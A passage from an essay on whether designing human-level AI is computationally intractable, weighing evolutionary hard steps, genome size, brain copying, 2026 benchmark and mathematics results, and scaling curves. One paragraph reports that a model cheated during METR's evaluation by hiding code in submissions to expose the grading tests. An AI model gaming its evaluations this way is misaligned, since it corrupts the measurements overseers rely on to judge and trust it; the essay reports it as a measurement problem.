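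That is a fair judgement, but Kosoy introduced the two modules to explain the timing, so their ability to explain it is not evidence for them. She didn't identify H in the brain or say what it computes. She was also more confident that a hard step existed than that it came between chimps and humans. In 2015 she said only that it must lie beyond the abilities of the AI software of the time.

### Whether there were any hard steps

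Mills and colleagues, who include geobiologists and astronomers, argue that evolution may have involved no hard steps. The popular candidates look improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But similar developments may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. The first successful lineage may also have kept others from emerging by occupying the available habitats.

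The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence that an evolutionary event happened twice could disappear. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from different bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species are known. If these species had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice. Human intelligence may be another example, since our ancestors may have driven Neanderthals and other close relatives to extinction.

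Mills and colleagues also have an explanation for why humans appeared so late. People can live permanently only where the air has more than about half the oxygen it has at sea level today. Oxygen has reliably stayed above that level for only about 400 million years, the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed our arrival, and low oxygen is a good candidate.

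They say they have not falsified the hard-steps model, only offered an alternative. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that between three and nine hard steps still explain most of the record reasonably well. Watson also defends the model. He counts human intelligence as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Astronomers may find out whether oxygen-producing life is common on other planets, but that would reveal little about how often intelligence follows.

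The dispute matters less for AGI than for the search for aliens. Developers don't have to invent photosynthesis or complex cells, because their computers run on electricity. Even if evolution depended on three or four very unlikely events, all of them may have solved problems that developers can skip. Kosoy's argument holds only if at least one of them improved how brains process information.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

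If intelligence evolved several times independently, it probably didn't take extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also clever. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants and dolphins also evolved intelligence independently.

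Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains like these from primitive nervous systems was probably not exceedingly hard. This reasoning works under SSA because a selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, not that anything similar evolved in octopuses.

They also give several reasons for caution:

- An octopus brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human level, much as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks.
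- Nervous systems themselves evolved only once, so their origin may have been very unlikely.
- The wormlike ancestor may have had some obscure feature that later brains depended on. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use proteins that were already present in a common ancestor.
- No other animal has reached human level, although this may be because the first species to do so prevents others from following.

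In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. It may require a hard step from the level of chimps, crows and octopuses. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain design, which we observe only because of a selection effect. Kosoy's account is the second, and a commenter on her essay observed that clever animals leave only a narrow range of abilities in which her hard step could lie. Shulman and Bostrom narrow it further, inferring from the timing with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

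Another commenter objected that getting from worm to chimp seemed harder than getting from chimp to human, where Kosoy had placed the difficulty. By 2015 computers could beat people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which no chimp can play, but couldn't recognise objects in a jungle or move limbs as precisely as a wolf does. Kosoy answered that the game-playing programs were very narrow and failed at creative work such as proving theorems.

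A third commenter proposed taking a clever animal whose common ancestor with humans was stupid and testing whether minor genetic changes could raise it to human-level intelligence. If they could, H would be either unnecessary or much more common than Kosoy supposed.

### How much had to be luck

Evolution builds genomes through successive small changes rather than trying whole genomes at random. Suppose an animal's success depends on 100 bits, and each correct bit helps a little by itself. Changing one bit at a time and keeping every improvement finds all 100 within 100 trials, whereas guessing them all at once could take 2¹⁰⁰. Natural selection is slower and less reliable, but it can accumulate information in the same way, so a long genome doesn't imply a lucky guess. Only the parts that give no advantage until they are complete have to appear by luck, and Kosoy's argument depends on H being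 such a part.

The size of the human genome puts an upper limit on how much information an intelligent brain has to inherit. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it contains at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of this has nothing to do with the brain. A commenter on Kosoy's essay stressed that brains develop from this material "over and over again, regularly, predictably, reproducibly". Growing a brain therefore doesn't require repeating any luck evolution may have needed to produce the genome.

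The genome bound weakens the argument that an AGI's Levin complexity must make design intractable, although it doesn't make an AGI easy to find, since there are about 2^6,000,000,000 strings of that length. The argument requires designers to have far less information than the program contains, but developers can start with trillions of bits of text. The comparison isn't exact, because a brain also needs a cell to read the genome and years of experience to learn from, and much of the text may be irrelevant. Still, evolution had to supply only a modest amount of information by the standards of machine learning.

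A step can also be hard for evolution without being hard for a designer. According to Kosoy, H appeared in a population of fairly large animals, which have far fewer offspring than bacteria. Ten million animals that each had one offspring a year for 100 million years would produce about 10¹⁵, or 2⁵⁰. If each had a 1 in 2⁷⁰ chance of being born with H, only about one such population in a million would acquire it. A computer that performs 5 × 10²⁶ operations could spend about 400,000 of them on each of 2⁷⁰ candidates. That may not be enough to test them properly, but the search would not be hopeless. AGI design would therefore be intractable only if H was much less likely than 1 in 2⁷⁰ per birth.

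Selection effects make such extreme luck less plausible. If intelligence can evolve in several ways, the most likely one will produce nearly all observers. Suppose H had a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of appearing suddenly, but intelligence had a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of evolving by a gradual route. For every civilisation that arose suddenly, about 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ would have arisen gradually. Kosoy therefore has to claim that every route to human-level intelligence is extremely unlikely, not just the one she describes.

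### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue that sceptics about AI may be wrong to take P ≠ NP for granted. Suppose people are the product of purely physical processes, and that producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then one of two things must be true:

- P = NP.
- An exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one that we observe only because of a selection effect.

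Guerzhoy thinks it is clearly better to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in an exponentially unlikely event, since some theorists already have that doubt. But the sceptical arguments depend on P ≠ NP, so a sceptic who accepts his advice has to give up those arguments.

Kosoy explicitly chooses the unlikely event, which, as we have seen, is reasonable under SSA but almost impossible to defend under SIA. The other option explains little by itself. If P = NP, a fast method for finding such organisms might exist, but we would still have to explain why natural selection works like that method.

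As Kosoy conceded, AGI design could be exponentially hard in general while human level remained achievable. That would avoid the dilemma, because evolution could then have reached human level without extraordinary luck, even if P ≠ NP. But in that case the claim of intractability is no reason to think that human-level AGI is infeasible.

This objection applies less to the Ingenia theorem, which is about learning to imitate people from examples, because evolution had no examples of human behaviour to imitate. But children do have examples, and they learn to behave like the people around them from far less data than developers use, so a child's brain must have an inductive bias that suits human behaviour. This shows that a suitable learner exists and runs fast enough, but not how hard it would be to design one.

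### Running evolution again

If evolution wasn't especially lucky, developers could in principle repeat it on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed from the number of neurons in all animals alive at one time, which they put at about 10²⁵, including 10²⁴ in insects. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ operations a second. They concluded that even another century of progress at the historical rate would not close the gap.

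Over a year, these figures come to between about 2¹²⁸ and 2¹⁷¹ operations. The search would therefore measure 128 to 171 bits on the scale of conditional Levin complexity, compared with about 90 for a large training run. No existing computer could perform that many operations, but the number is fixed and far smaller than the 2^1,000,000 steps that a blind search for a million-bit program would take.

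The estimated amount of computation may also be far too high. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, and it favors intelligence only when the benefits outweigh the extra energy a larger brain needs. A designer could select for intelligence directly and give the simulated animals gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all they know, this could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 would bring even the most detailed simulation down to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but a reduction of 5 would leave even the crudest out of reach. However, their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. And if evolution did need extraordinary luck, developers would have to simulate a vast number of planets.

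### Copying the brain

Kosoy concluded that if people can't design an AGI from scratch, they would have to reverse-engineer the human brain, then either improve E or extract H and write a new E for it. They could not design a better H, so it was unclear how far such a mind could surpass ours. She expected the work to take a government project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes.

Patricia Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, argue in *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021) that the first stage of such a project is intractable. They treat cognitive science as a computational problem in which the scientist observes behaviour and must infer a theory that could explain it. They prove that several versions of this problem are intractable or even uncomputable. However, these are worst-case results, like the Ingenia theorem. They show that no efficient method can explain every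 possible pattern of behaviour, but human behaviour may be easier to explain than the hardest cases.

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij object to the whole idea of reverse-engineering the mind. They distinguish two kinds of reverse-engineering, copying a substance and copying a computer, and argue that neither suits something nobody engineered. Their example of a substance is Chinese porcelain, which Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce with materials such as glass, soapstone and animal bones. Their example of a computer is the IBM System/360, which engineers in the Soviet Union and allied countries copied.

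Guest and colleagues describe the search for porcelain as a formal problem. Given a set of possible ingredients, a set of possible methods and a list of the target's properties, the task is to find ingredients and a method that produce all of those properties. Just 30 ingredients allow about a billion combinations, before counting the methods. Guest and colleagues accuse many neuroscientists of treating the mind in the same way when they take a similarity between an artificial network and a brain as evidence that the two work alike. If the mind is a computer, as these scientists believe, this inference is mistaken, because very different mechanisms can carry out the same computation.

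This is a good reason not to assume that a successful copy explains the original, but a weaker reason to think that copying must fail. The European search for porcelain succeeded despite the huge number of combinations. Johann Böttger, an alchemist in Saxony, produced true porcelain in 1708, four years before a Jesuit missionary sent home the first of his letters describing the Chinese method. Other Europeans produced soft-paste porcelain and bone china, which were close enough for many buyers. Someone who only wants a machine that performs as well as a person could likewise accept one that works differently.

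Scientists can examine the brain itself as well as the behaviour it produces. An attacker who can't work out a cipher's key from its output may still be able to read the key from the device's memory. Similarly, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a particular brain would reproduce H even if nobody knew what H was or how it worked. The simulation would need extremely precise measurements and a great deal of computing power, but not a search through possible programs or a theory of cognition. Kosoy's other proposal, extracting H and attaching it to a new E, is much more vulnerable to these objections, because scientists would need to know which parts of the brain make up H and what they compute.

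## What do the AI systems built so far show?

Kosoy expected people to reach superhuman intelligence by copying and modifying the human brain, because she thought designing an AGI from scratch was probably intractable. AI companies have instead trained neural networks on text and then on tasks whose results a computer can check, without having to reverse-engineer a brain. By late 2026, one of these systems had helped prove a mathematical conjecture that had been open since 1859. This goes against much of what Kosoy expected, but it is harder to say whether it counts against her conjecture about intractability.

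### Proving theorems

In the discussion of *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Kosoy gave proving mathematical theorems and formulating theories of physics as examples of creative work that narrow AI couldn't do. A commenter replied that proving theorems is a fairly narrow task once someone has written the statement, the axioms and the rules of inference in a formal language. Programs that did this already existed in 2015, but people were still better at it. The commenter guessed that the programs lacked human heuristics, such as the ability to picture mathematical structures in space.

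The research organisation Epoch AI measures AI progress in mathematics with FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems. It launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025. The best score at the time was 6.25 per cent, by OpenAI's o4-mini, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a Manifold prediction-market question from the day of the announcement. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100 per cent in a run that began on 29 September.

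The latest scores are for a corrected set of problems, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the problems Epoch AI held back, so there is no sign that this access raised its score.

Open problems are a better test, because nobody could have leaked the answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved 63 per cent of these problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full and partial solutions cover about 9 per cent of them.

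Many of these claims still lack independent verification. Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error that invalidated one argument, along with two papers that depended on it. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

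Even a valid Lean proof may not prove what the accompanying paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The team found that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hansen thought the code contained a solution, but a different one from the written one.

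The best-verified result came from Anthropic. On 20 November its mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

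- Number theorists and Lean experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the statement in the library.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

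Sutherland published his own record of the checks, which found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

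These checks establish that the proof is correct, but they don't show how much of it was Claude's work. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". By his account, he and Claude worked together for months, and Claude did most of the work at the end.

Kosoy's example of theorem proving no longer works. Either these systems are narrow AI, and narrow AI can do creative mathematics, or developers have found more general programs without copying the brain. But the commenter may be right that theorem proving is a narrow task, in which case success at it is only modest evidence of general intelligence.

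None of these results tests her other example, formulating theories of physics. OpenAI says a model has proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, but such a proof would only give an existing theory a firm mathematical foundation. The company has also withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it.

### Results about intractability itself

Some of the new mathematics concerns the assumptions that complexity theorists use to argue that problems are hard. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves at most three variables. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Kosoy's conjecture has the same form, with program length in place of the number of variables.

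On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic has announced an algorithm that would also disprove it. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported in November that experts had yet to confirm the claims. If they are correct, 3-SAT doesn't take exponential time, so a reduction from 3-SAT can't show that AGI design does. AGI design could still be intractable. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that the claims leave P versus NP open. For example, an algorithm for 3-SAT could have a running time of 2^(n/log n), which grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c > 0 but faster than any polynomial.

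The claimed algorithm would also be useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the proof's parameters when the method starts to improve on exhaustive search, without taking a position on whether the proof is correct. The version that achieves the claimed speed does so only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, which are too large for any computer to store. So a claim about exponential growth could turn out to be false without any problem of realistic size becoming easier to solve.

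### Tasks that are harder to check

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent for the new model in September. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares this with the 63 per cent that ARC Prize measured. OpenAI's score came from a set-up that used its own methods for managing the information in the model's context, while ARC Prize's came from the standard set-up it uses to compare developers. Both scores are a very large improvement in six months, but the gap between them means that some of the ability comes from the software around the model.

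The nonprofit METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests how long a task an AI system can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates that this horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

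Cheating can also distort the results. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

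METR then extended its measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks. The main finding is in the title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

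This is probably because many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, which changes a network's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. It works best when a computer can quickly check whether the model has succeeded, as with a formal proof or a piece of code. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

Like Levin's universal search, this kind of training depends on a quick test, and developers have none for general intelligence. The weakness in judgement may therefore result from the lack of a good test, so it doesn't show that programs with good judgement would be exponentially hard to find if developers had one.

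### The cost of better predictions

If designing intelligence is exponentially hard, one might expect the cost of each improvement to rise steeply. In some respects it does. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token of text. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss falls roughly as a power of the computation C used in training:

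loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Halving the loss requires increasing C by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million. If training computation grows fivefold a year, this takes between eight and nine years. The increase is enormous, but computation grows as the 20th power of 1/loss, which a complexity theorist would call polynomial rather than exponential.

Even a perfect predictor can't always know what a person will write next, so some loss will remain however much computation is used. Kaplan's formula leaves out this minimum and implies that enough computation could bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. Later researchers therefore fitted formulas that include a minimum loss, and measured how quickly a model approaches it. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected their estimates in *Chinchilla Scaling*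 (2024). Both papers give separate exponents for the size of the model and the amount of data, and combining these gives the figures below.

| Fit | Quantity that falls | Exponent | Computation needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Whole loss | 0.05 | About 1,000,000 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Loss above the minimum | 0.15 | About 90 times as much |
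| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Loss above the minimum | 0.18 | About 50 times as much |

The later figures look much better partly because they describe a different quantity. None of the three studies determines how low the loss must be for a model to perform as well as a person. The studies also cover one family of methods, while Kosoy's conjecture is about every possible method.

### Exponential on one scale, polynomial on another

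Measures of ability may be more relevant than prediction error. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Since 2024 the highest score has risen by about 15 points a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If we attribute all the progress to computation, each additional point requires about 11 per cent more computation. The computation needed to reach a score I is then proportional to 5^(I/15), so it grows exponentially with the score.

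Measured by METR's time horizon, however, ability has recently grown faster than computation. The horizon has been doubling about every four months, so it grows eightfold in a year. If computation grows fivefold in the same year, it is proportional to about H^0.77, where H is the horizon.

| Measure | Change in a year | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, I | 15 points more | Proportional to 5^(I/15), which is exponential |
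| Time horizon, H | 8 times as long | Proportional to H^0.77, which is less than linear |

Both rows describe roughly the same systems over the same period. The growth looks exponential in one and polynomial in the other only because the measures have different scales. Rescaling a single benchmark can have the same effect. If we define a new score J = 2^(I/15), which doubles whenever the index I rises by 15 points, the computation is proportional to about J^2.3, which is polynomial. J ranks the systems in the same order as I, and the computation each system used is unchanged.

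So no curve of this kind can show whether the computation needed for intelligence grows exponentially, unless there is a reason to prefer one scale. Kosoy's conjecture avoids this problem by measuring computation against the length of the program in bits, which nobody can rescale at will. But the curves don't show program length, and the size of a trained network is no substitute because a much shorter program might do equally well.

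The curves also combine the effects of more computers, better training methods and better data. The improvements in methods and data have reduced the computation needed for a given score over time. The amount of computation developers use is therefore only an upper limit on what a system needs, whereas intractability is a claim about the lower limit.

An upper limit can still refute a claim that a particular ability is out of reach. Given the code and data, the conditional Levin complexity of a model from a large training run is at most about 90 bits, and a hundred times as much computation would add less than seven bits. So designers with the knowledge and data of the 2020s could feasibly find programs that do whatever these systems can do. The limit applies only to abilities that a trained system has shown, so it doesn't cover the judgement that METR found lacking.

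### AI systems as AI researchers

Kosoy's conjecture applies to AI designers too. If it is true, AI systems that help design their successors may speed up the work but can't avoid the exponential growth in difficulty. Evidence about how much they help has started to appear, though most comes from the companies that sell them.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

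METR studied Anthropic from inside the company between August and October. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the speedup, and credited most of it to the use of AI. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

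Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its estimate may exaggerate the improvement, because the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Still, some well-informed people had expected less. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

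In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the systems can complete only much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a benchmark. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published figures of the same quality.

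METR and Naam may both be right, since they studied different companies, and METR estimated how fast new models improve on tests while Naam looked at how much work a model can do unaided. A research team can become much faster with AI assistants that can't yet work alone for long.

Neither finding is much evidence for or against intractability. METR's "twice the rate" means twice as many index points a year, so a different scale would give a different figure. Progress can also speed up when difficulty is exponential, with every extra point taking 11 per cent more work, as long as the amount of work grows fast enough. A slowdown wouldn't support Kosoy either, because progress would also slow under polynomial difficulty if resources stopped growing.

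### If these systems are not AGI

Sceptics have good reasons to deny that the systems of 2026 perform about as well as humans across a very wide range of tasks. The systems' results on judgement and in everyday work are poor, and some of their most impressive scores fall under stricter tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. When testers rebuilt the benchmark without historical flaws, which a model might have read about, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 39 per cent, according to noze.

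Success in mathematics is uneven as well. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each problem. To succeed, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without help. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems. Few human mathematicians would solve two such problems. This test is a fairer measure of what a system can do on demand than a list of its successes.

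In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, called OpenAI's solution of an Erdős problem in May "clearly impressive" but urged readers to be sceptical and check the details. Van Rooij and colleagues would presumably go further and call such systems decoys. That label doesn't fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether Claude seems human. But the proof doesn't contradict their theorem, which is about imitating people rather than solving problems.

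If the sceptics are right that something essential is missing, Kosoy could say that it is H, the hard module she believes evolution found by luck. But she would have to explain what H contributes, since proving theorems, one of her main examples of creative work, apparently doesn't require it. H might contribute judgement about open-ended questions. In that case, her account predicts that AI systems will remain weak at such judgement however much computation and data developers use, unless they copy H from people.

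She could also say that developers have already copied part of it. Without examining the brain, they trained their models on trillions of words that human brains produced, and this text may contain traces of whatever H does. On this view, the models were not designed from scratch, so her conjecture about AGI that is designed from scratch remains untested. This is a reasonable defence, though reinforcement learning has since taught the models things that were not in the text. It also requires her to disagree with van Rooij and colleagues, who treat learning from human behaviour as another instance of the intractability of design. If training on human writing can transfer the hard part of intelligence to a machine, such learning is a way around that intractability.

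## What would count as proof or refutation?

Kosoy's conjecture is compatible with almost any existing AI system, partly because she never specified which programs count as AGI or how much help a designer may have. A rigorous theorem would have to specify both. It would also need a family of problems of increasing size, a realistic range of cases, a passing score below the best possible, explicit assumptions, and a bound that matters at realistic sizes.

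### A target and a family

The target needs a mathematical definition. Guerzhoy notes that without one, researchers could at best test empirically whether a hard problem reduces to learning human behaviour.

The Legg-Hutter measure is precise, but it depends heavily on the choice of programming language. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research on the theory of intelligent agents, points out that no theorem limits how much a change of language can alter an agent's score, although such a theorem exists for Kolmogorov complexity. For example, if a language could describe "play chess against an average player" in one bit, chess would carry half the weight and Deep Blue would score at least about half the maximum. A hardness theorem therefore has to be stated for a specific language or hold for every reasonable one.

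A theorem about one fixed AGI can't show that creating it is intractable, because a program that prints its code is a fast algorithm even if nobody knows the code. A proof of intractability has to cover a family of ever larger problems or limit the information designers start with, as Levin's bound does.

Defining a family isn't enough if the intelligence measure is fixed. Each instance of the design problem then consists of a program length, a time limit and a score threshold. If we round the threshold to one of n levels and allow time limits of up to n³, there are at most n⁵ instances with programs of up to n bits. But the number of satisfiability (SAT) formulas grows exponentially with their length. Piotr Berman proved in 1978 that, unless P = NP, nobody can efficiently translate SAT into a problem with so few instances.

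He reasons that such a translation would give a fast way to solve SAT. One could fix the variables one at a time and translate each partly assigned formula into an instance of the design problem. When two of these formulas translate to the same instance, either both are satisfiable or neither is, so one can be discarded. The number left to examine grows at most polynomially. The usual way of proving that AGI design is NP-hard therefore requires making the measure part of the input. Design with a fixed measure could still take exponential time, but proving that would require a different method.

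### What the designer may know

The difficulty of a problem can depend on what help is available. Kearns and Valiant showed that learning finite automata from random examples is as hard as breaking certain codes. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes methods that learn them with a polynomial number of questions if the learner can do two things:

- choose an input and see what the automaton outputs
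- propose an automaton and, if it is wrong, get an input on which it fails.

AI developers can often choose what data to collect by running experiments or asking people what they would do. A theorem about designers who only receive random examples wouldn't apply to them.

Kosoy's overview also describes a game in which an agent types an n-bit password into a terminal. The right password leads to a state where the agent collects rewards, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. A program with the password built in is only slightly longer than n bits and succeeds immediately. A designer who can only try passwords needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for a 100-bit password.

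This lower bound is exponential in program length and doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. But it fails if the designer can read the terminal's code and copy the password. If the code contains only a scrambled version of the password, as on a well-run website, the bound again depends on the unproved assumption that nobody can unscramble it. The game also has no bearing on human-level intelligence, because people can't guess 100-bit passwords either.

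### Typical cases and good enough answers

The passing score has to be low enough for humans to reach, or the theorem won't apply to human-level AGI. Kosoy notes that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the environment may contain traps, which are irreversible mistakes such as jumping off a cliff. This is true even for an agent that has narrowed the possibilities down to a few simple environments. But people don't avoid every trap, so an AGI doesn't need the best plan. Kosoy says fast methods might still find good plans, and she lists how good those plans can be as a research topic.

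The theorem must also specify which environments or data the designer typically faces. Guerzhoy argues that this requires evidence about the world as well as mathematics. Whether machines can learn to make predictions depends on what our universe is like, so any argument that they can't must include premises about it. Without such premises, the hard cases may be ones no designer faces.

### Assumptions and constants

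Different assumptions support different conclusions. P ≠ NP may be enough to show that the worst cases are hard, but showing that typical cases are hard would probably require assuming that one-way functions exist. If the recent claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis are correct, a theorem that relied on it would no longer support its conclusion. Stating the assumption explicitly lets readers check whether it has since been disproved.

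The theorem also needs definite numbers. Suppose designing an AGI of n bits takes at least 2^(cn) steps, and an AGI requires 6 billion bits, which is about the most that the human genome can contain. Even if c is only one in 60 million, that means at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps. But if the bound only applies to programs of more than a trillion bits, it doesn't rule out designing this AGI in fewer steps. Bounds in complexity theory often hold only "once n is large enough", which leaves open whether anyone will ever build a program that large.

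### Substituting a task that machines can learn

A quick way to test a proposed proof is to replace AGI with something developers have already built. If every step still holds, the proof would also show that building the existing thing is intractable, so it doesn't prove that AGI is. The Ingenia theorem fails this test when labelled photographs replace human behaviour, and Kosoy's count of candidate programs fails it when a word processor replaces AGI.

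The test gets harder to pass as AI improves. In 2015 the obvious substitutes were chess programs and object recognition, and Kosoy could answer that these were narrow. A proof today would have to rely on some property of AGI missing from systems that can write software and solve very hard mathematical problems.

Optimistic arguments should pass a similar test that replaces AGI with a task that is probably infeasible. For example, someone might argue that enough training will find a suitable program because one exists, it is short and fast, and plenty of data is available. Those premises also hold for a program that predicts the output of a stream cipher with a fixed key, but training probably won't find that program.

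### Why a full proof would settle P versus NP

Suppose a computer can estimate the intelligence of any program in polynomial time. For example, a fast generator might produce random, time-limited environments, and a program's score might be its average reward, from 0 to 1. By a standard inequality in statistics, a fixed set of about 3.5 billion environments is enough to score every program of up to a million bits to within 0.01, with 99 per cent confidence. The number of environments needed grows only in proportion to program length, so scoring takes polynomial time.

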